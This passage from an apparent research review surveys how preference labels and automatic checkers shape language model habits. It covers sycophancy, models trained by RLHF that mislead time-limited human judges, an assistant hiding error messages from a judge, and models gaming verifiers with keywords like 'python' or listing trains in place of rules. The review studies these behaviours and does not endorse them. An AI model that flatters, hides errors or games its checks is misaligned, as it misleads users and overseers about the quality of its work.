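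Newer results also suggest that accuracy is more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO results were similarly good for all reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark. Top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they were built from a different base model than the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that plain accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and a few even help. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

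Lamparth and colleagues prove that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable with a fixed test set. They construct four base policies for which the same reward model, bias correction and test data lead to different outcomes, ranging from a real improvement to a loss of true reward. No score calculated from the test data can distinguish these cases, even if testers know the true reward of every response. Testers also need to examine responses from the optimised policies and measure habits other than the one they meant to correct. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of bias corrections, and none reported all the evidence this requires.

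### Over-optimisation without biased labels

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration that too much optimisation can backfire. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimised policies against the trained models, the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then levelled off or fell.

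Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also considered the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further from the base policy therefore stops helping once K reaches about log M. To test the dependence on M, they labelled pairs with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain from best-of-N, with up to 8,192 candidates, closely followed √log M, which is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

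In both studies, the gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The labels therefore had no bias relative to the standard, so a format gap can't explain the over-optimisation. It comes from the reward model's imperfect learning, which can cause over-optimisation whatever question the annotators answered. More comparisons help, but slowly. When Aouad and colleagues randomly changed a third of the labels, the gain still grew at about the same rate.

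More labels would not help with the muscle claim, because the reward model has already learned the annotators' preferences perfectly in that case. The increase in agreement comes entirely from the preferences recorded in the labels, but the format gap may account for only part of it. Annotators who know that muscle doesn't turn into fat may prefer the friendlier answer because the form asks which reply is better. Asking them whether the claim is true would remove that part of the bias. Annotators who share the user's mistake would get both questions wrong.

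The bias measure used by Shapira and colleagues combines the two causes, and their experiments don't separate them. Shapira and colleagues suggest studying the second cause by comparing people who label responses to their own prompts with independent annotators. The first group shares the user's beliefs by definition, so its labels should favour agreement more, but they have not tested this conjecture.

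## Which habits of chat models have been traced to narrow preference labels?

Preference labels can teach a chat model a bad habit for two reasons. Annotators may like the habit, in which case almost any question about which reply is better would lead them to reward it. Or the labeling question may leave out something they care about, such as whether the advice works, in which case a better question would lead them to reward something else. To tell which reason applies, researchers need to change only the question and train a model on each set of labels.

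Few studies come close to this. The table starts with the habit where the evidence that the question matters is strongest, and ends with the one that annotators' tastes explain most easily.

| Habit | Verification question | Task question |
|---|---|---|
| Asking too few questions and giving advice that only pleases at first | Which reply looks better now? | Which reply will leave the user better off? |
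| Convincing wrong answers | Can I find a mistake in the time I have? | What is the right answer? |
| Sycophancy | Which reply is more helpful? | Is the user right, and what should I tell them? |
| Loss of variety | Which of these two answers is better? | How should answers vary across many requests? |
| Long, heavily formatted or overconfident replies | Which reply is better? | How much does this user need to read, and how sure can I be? |

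### Judging too early

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child. One reply gives a dose for an average six-year-old, and the other asks what the child weighs. An annotator may prefer the first because it contains an answer. An annotator who also saw the parent reply "12 kilos" and get the right dose might prefer the second.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, labelled replies by comparing what happens after a simulated user responds to each one. Models trained on these labels answered questions better than models trained on ordinary single-turn labels. The new labels could also teach a model when to ask a clarifying question and when to answer directly.

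If annotators simply disliked being asked questions, showing them one more turn should make little difference. But simulated users may be more patient than real ones, who sometimes give up when a chatbot asks for details. The experiment is therefore better evidence that single-turn labels undervalue useful questions than it is of how many questions people will tolerate.

Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to advice in *RLHS*. Suppose a shopper asks whether a phone case is waterproof, and the assistant says yes without knowing. The shopper is happy with the answer until the phone gets wet. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates the advice immediately, while in RLHS the evaluator first sees a simulated outcome of following it.

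Across three simulated consulting tasks and experiments with people, training on these later judgements left users significantly better off than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The evaluators could apply the same preferences in both cases, but they had more information when they judged later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of decisions that play out in several stages.

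*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a shopping test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. We would expect higher ratings and less honest advice if raters reward advice before they can test it, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the timing of the ratings caused the change.

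### Wrong answers that pass inspection

An annotator with three minutes to check a long text can often only say whether they noticed a mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to notice mistakes.

In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

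| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy in any of the three settings. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

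The programming task is the clearest example of how a narrow question can cause this. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

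After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set but every test the evaluator tried. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues then trained models with better rewards, based on the correct answer for the reading task and the full set of tests for the programming task. These models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. Because the programming problems stayed the same while the reward checked more, this comparison is good evidence that a narrow check can produce convincing errors. But the original programming reward came from a program that imitated people's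 habits, not from labels people supplied.

The reading results are harder to interpret. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The policy received a story cut to fewer than 500 tokens, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The policy had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing.

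They then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

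This rerun covers one of the three settings and includes no human evaluations. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, though they found that roughly a third of its problems were also cut short.

Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would try to avoid such cuts. The result is still relevant to the format gap, because a reward model that isn't given the story can only score an argument on whether it sounds right, which is an extreme case of a narrow question. Restoring the story fixed the problem, but the policy and the reward model got it back at the same time, so we can't tell how much the change to the reward model contributed.

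### Judges who see only part of the work

Chat models increasingly work with tools and files that their users never look at. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when a judge sees only part of what the model did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the judge reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about an installation, either the assistant never tried it, or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error.

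Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8, and half of all attempts fail. An assistant that shows its errors then averages 2.5 points per attempt (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5), while one that hides them averages 1 point (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8).

A trusting judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, so they value it at −0.8. To this judge, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.6 points, and RLHF will teach the assistant to hide them. If the judge instead puts the chance at 90%, hiding errors appears to be worth 1.4 points, and the assistant will learn to show them.

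Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better to the judge partly because it makes the judge overestimate its work. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. For example, a doctoral student might spend an entire weekly meeting proving they worked hard, leaving no time to plan the next week.

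They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if no policy is both truly best and the one that looks best to the judge. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that the judge wants the right outcome and forms preferences from what they believe happened, so the judge's goals can't be the cause.

In four toy simulations with an artificial judge, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version given a model of what the judge could see and how the judge interpreted it found the best policy in three of the four. In the remaining case, the labels contained too little information to identify the right goal, even with a perfect model of the judge. Real developers would also have to work out what each annotator believes about the parts hidden from that annotator.

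### Agreeing with the user

The evidence on sycophancy is more extensive but less direct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features.

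The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, annotators favoured both truthful replies and replies that matched the user's beliefs. Matching beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

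Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with them to replies that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates.

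Crowd workers generally preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else's false belief and had no internet access to check it, so their mistakes probably came more from not knowing the answer or being persuaded by the writing than from enjoying being agreed with. If so, asking them "Is this true?" would fix only some of the errors.

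Choosing the best of up to 32 replies with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. When the team added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation being scored, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies. This suggests that it had learned something about truth that it didn't use with the usual prompt. But the annotators' question hadn't changed, so this doesn't show what the reward model would have learned from different labels.

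### Does the way people label change how much they reward agreement?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade about 42,000 examples from three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

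| Dataset and annotators | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers imagining that they wrote the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users comparing replies to their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they label replies to their own prompts, and these figures are a rough test of that. Chatbot Arena users rewarded agreement slightly less than the crowd workers across all claims, but far more for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The datasets also differ in prompts, replies and annotators, so the labelling method may not be the cause of these differences.

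Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that labels can mislead a reward model even when annotators reward agreement for good reasons. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with users who are wrong.

A separate training experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the grading question. The team had a language model grade replies using criteria that either emphasised a value, such as empathy or supportiveness, or played it down. After 1,000 training steps, a small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised the value than when they played it down. This shows that changing the grading question can change how sycophantic a model becomes. However, the effect was small even though the team had searched for values likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values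 sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings show whether a user liked a reply, usually before the user can know whether following it was a good idea. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

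Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such a test can easily miss the problem because it measures much the same thing as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results.

The case supports the view that a narrow signal can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from removing the changes one at a time. Users may also have wanted more flattery, in which case the ratings recorded their preferences accurately.

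### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference labels were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train on those labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. In one test, the researchers asked models factual questions, argued against their correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one.

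| Model | Base model | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training raised this kind of sycophancy in only one model family. Two other tests measured agreement with users' opinions and emotional validation. Across all three tests and all three families, models trained only to imitate good answers were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of test and family, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

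This is strong evidence that preference labels did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. But all three families used methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, so the results may not apply to RLHF with a separate reward model. The example answers may also reflect earlier preference training. OpenAI says existing models write some of the answers it uses for imitation, and a new model could copy sycophancy from them.

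In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted toward that answer, and they gave more weight to a professor than to someone who is usually wrong. This behaviour comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

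When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, base models mostly kept the answer, while the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, models dropped correct answers most often after imitation training, and preference training then reduced this. In the OLMo 2 family, they did so more often after every training stage. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which training on warmer conversations, without any preference labels, made five models affirm users' false beliefs roughly 40% more often.

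The two studies of training stages seem to disagree about base models, possibly because they challenged the models differently. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Yang and colleagues, who found that base models often caved, used increasingly forceful rebuttals with justifications and citations. A base model may ignore a bare objection but treat such rebuttals as evidence.

Counting changed answers can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer over the alternatives, and found that this lead grew two- to twentyfold after base training, while accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points. A more confident model changes its answer less often even if the user's claim influences it just as much, and it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

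Preference labels can therefore add to sycophancy, but much of it has other sources. According to Shapira and colleagues, most of the evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy is observational. The studies described here also don't show whether the labels that do cause sycophancy came from annotators who like agreement or from annotators who would have rejected it if the form had asked about truth.

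### The same answer every time

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot for a story about a lighthouse, and the keeper is always called Elias. Each reader may enjoy their story, and an annotator comparing two stories has no reason to object to the name. Only someone who sees many stories would notice the repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes such habits as fingerprints that differ between models, with Google's Gemma often using "Elara" and other models using "Elias".

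Comparing single answers can reduce variety even when annotators only slightly prefer one. If two names get equal scores, the ideal RLHF policy uses them as often as the base policy does. But if the base policy uses two names equally often and 55% of annotators prefer one, the ideal policy uses that name 88% of the time at β = 10. The annotators compared single answers and were not asked whether they wanted nearly every story to use that name.

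Annotators may also share a taste for the ordinary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues on typicality bias, the tendency to prefer answers that a base model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this bias adds α × ln π_base(y | x) to each answer's score, where α measures its strength. For equally good answers, the ideal policy is then proportional to:

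π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ)

If the base policy gives three names probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and αβ is 2, cubing and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%. A perfect reward model would reproduce this bias, so collecting more labels wouldn't remove it.

The evidence from training stages is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. This isn't necessarily bad for factual questions, which often have one right answer.

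The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the "Elias" lighthouse stories in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model could have copied the name from those stories without anyone preferring it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option more than 94% of the time when every option should have been equally likely. In some cases, the most likely option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. The paper attributes this to post-training for following instructions, which can involve much more than preference labels.

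*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers can vary too much instead of too little. To test the role of the labels, researchers could train one model on judgements of single answers and another on judgements of whole sets of answers. The studies above compare training stages or trace examples, so they can't separate the effect of the label format from that of a shared preference for familiar answers.

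### Length, formatting and confidence

Long replies win more often than short ones in preference datasets, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. They also cite a study of crowdsourced votes in which adjusting for length substantially changed the ranking of chat models. Reward models may also favour superficial features such as paragraph breaks, bold text or exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

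Reward models may score longer replies higher simply because those replies often contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for this by using maths questions, where short and long answers can be equally correct. An older reward model scored the longer answers higher, but some of the best current ones overcorrect and penalise length. The old finding that reward models score long answers higher may therefore not hold for newer models.

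Length also has less influence in some datasets than people often assume. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate replies each. The reward model chose the longest reply for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance. The chosen replies were on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31.

People sometimes prefer shorter replies. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 cases from Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter reply, although the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. The researchers selected these cases for that preference, so the sample doesn't show how common it is, but it does show that a reward model that always favours length would be wrong in many cases.

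There is better evidence that the question put to judges affects how much they favor confident wording. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, a more confident, scholarly or flattering style swayed judges far more often when they compared replies than when they scored them separately. But the judges were language models, and the experiment didn't test whether chatbots trained on those verdicts sound more confident.

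The studies of length don't compare formats in this way. A user who needs a single number loses time reading a long reply, while an annotator has to read both replies anyway and may not hold the extra time against the longer one. In that case, the question annotators are asked would help explain why length is rewarded, but annotators who simply like detailed answers would produce the same labels.

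## Does an automatic checker close the gap?

Automatic checking avoids several problems with preference labels. Flattery and fatigue don't affect a program that compares an answer with a key, and the program judges each response on its own instead of comparing two. But its labels still answer a narrower question than the model is asked, because it can test only what a developer has programmed it to test.

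### What each checker leaves out

| Checker | Verification question | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Does the final answer match? | The reasoning |
| Unit tests | Does the program give the expected output for these inputs? | Its output for other inputs, and whether it does what the user needs |
| Rubric | Does the text meet each item on this list? | Anything missing from the list, and the text as a whole |
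| Proof checker | Does this proof establish this formal statement? | Whether the statement says what its author meant |

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. This result passes a check against an answer key because the key doesn't cover the working. Such a check also usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests expect 5 for the inputs 2 and 5, and 9 for 1 and 9. A program that always returns the second number passes both tests. More tests would catch this mistake but could miss others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' measured success by up to 28.9%.

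Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rules out faulty steps. But the formal statement being proved may differ from what its author meant. If the author accidentally writes "every number above 5 and below 3", any claim about those numbers is trivially true because none exist. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five collections of Lean problems and confirmed 398 of them by machine. Some defects made a problem trivial, and others made it impossible.

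Checkers also make mistakes on their own narrow questions. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested maths checkers on rewritten answers mathematically identical to the key. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found a checker that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

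### How often the reward is right

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Researchers combine the two in one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the probability that a correct response earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative for one that rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

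In GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, the policy writes a group of responses to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how this changes p, the share of wrong responses. They assume that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong response and equally likely to reject any correct one. The result is:

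rate of change of p = −η × (J / s) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the training steps and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong responses die out if J is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect checker, and take over if J is below zero. If the policy never solves the problem, p is 1 and nothing changes, because there is no correct response to reinforce.

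Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python while randomly altering its rewards. As predicted, it improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero. But a model that learns more slowly does worse if training stops at a fixed point. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 when the rewards had no errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

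Other studies also found that training can tolerate a lot of random error. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

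Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses at once. When they did this 20% of the time, the model's final score was within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, though the 95% interval ranged from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

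Reversing the checker's results for 10% of individual responses did more harm than reversing them for 10% of whole groups. One likely reason is that GRPO normally leaves the policy unchanged when every response in a group is correct, and reversing all the results still leaves the scores equal. Reversing just one gives a correct response a lower score than the rest, and training then discourages it. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem was used in training, and note that this does not represent a checker that makes the same errors every time.

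Results from Qwen models also call for some caution. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards, with a J of zero, improved a Qwen maths model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so estimates of how much error training can tolerate may be too optimistic for other models.

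### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to use a word that the checker always accepts, but random errors have no pattern for it to learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could calculate every correct answer. They then added one flaw at a time to the checker.

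| Flaw in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises later than usual |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rises much later than usual |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses |

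Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw. Both words earned the same reward, but the models used them differently. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to work through the sum. To use "python", the models wrote a short program and made up its output, which was usually wrong. Once nearly every response earned a reward, the models had little left to learn from.

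J would not have predicted the collapse. The "python" checker accepted every correct answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could not be negative. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to earn a reward, but here training could shift the policy toward the kind that always did. The false-positive rate also rose during training as more responses contained the word, so a low rate at the start gave little protection.

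A less obvious flaw had a similar effect. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy stopped rising too early. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept these wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This version made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the checker pushed the models to miss in one direction.

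The models also learned to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, one model switched to Chinese. Another repeated English words in a way that made the language detector fail. Both still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their accuracy eventually rose.

Egashira and colleagues designed these flaws themselves, but flaws that nobody planned can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the checker, a language model, often accepted responses that merely began like a piece of reasoning. After training against this checker, the policy produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the checker accepted.

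### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that makes no mistakes on the question it checks. They gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the direction. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. One good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

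A model can write the same rule in many ways, so the checker doesn't compare the wording with a model answer. It applies the submitted rule to the trains and tests whether each gets the right direction. But the "rule" could also be a list:

- train0 goes east
- train1 goes west

This list passes the check, although it gives no information about any other train. The checker tests whether the submission labels these trains correctly, while the task is to find what the eastbound trains have in common. The instructions explicitly asked for the pattern in the trains' attributes, so the list doesn't answer the researchers' question.

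To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars but leave colours and other attributes alone. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can use it on models whose reasoning they can't see.

A submission counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming. The table shows the number of shortcuts among 250 tasks at each level of difficulty, for every model that used any, and for GPT-5 mini at low effort. Effort is how much a model reasons before it answers.

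| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 were on medium or hard tasks. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, but it also solved more tasks properly.

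The original check would also have ranked the models wrongly. On the hard tasks, it would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers and only 50% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 nano actually solved 3% of these tasks.

Some shortcuts looked like proper rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, which it named individually. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training also rewards hiding a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 wrote its list in the form of a rule because the task required a rule.

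None of the models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, used a shortcut. The evidence that RLVR leads to shortcuts is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR used no shortcuts either. But OLMo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo 3, used 13 shortcuts.

A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the check with renamed trains. The maximum reward was 10.

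In the run that used the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the score on the renamed trains levelled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the checker differed between the runs, so this is direct evidence that training with a narrow check can lead a model to use shortcuts.

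The experiment covers one small model with one run per checker, and the whole study uses a single benchmark about trains. Helff and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The renaming test can also miss a shortcut. A list that describes every eastbound train by its colours and lengths, without names, would pass the test even if it failed on new trains.

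### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less damage from a flawed checker that developers actually use. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained one group of small models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extended set, keeping everything else the same. The main predictions and analyses were preregistered.

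The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang then scored both groups on new problems using the larger sets of tests, and the models trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Both groups improved over the model they started from, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small difference.

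Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or ran out of time. The original tests therefore did reward wrong programs, but fewer than the number that failed the extra tests.

The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and these programs didn't become a larger share of the rewarded ones during training. On the problem with the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The models seem to have kept making their old mistakes and sometimes been rewarded for them, without learning to exploit the tests.

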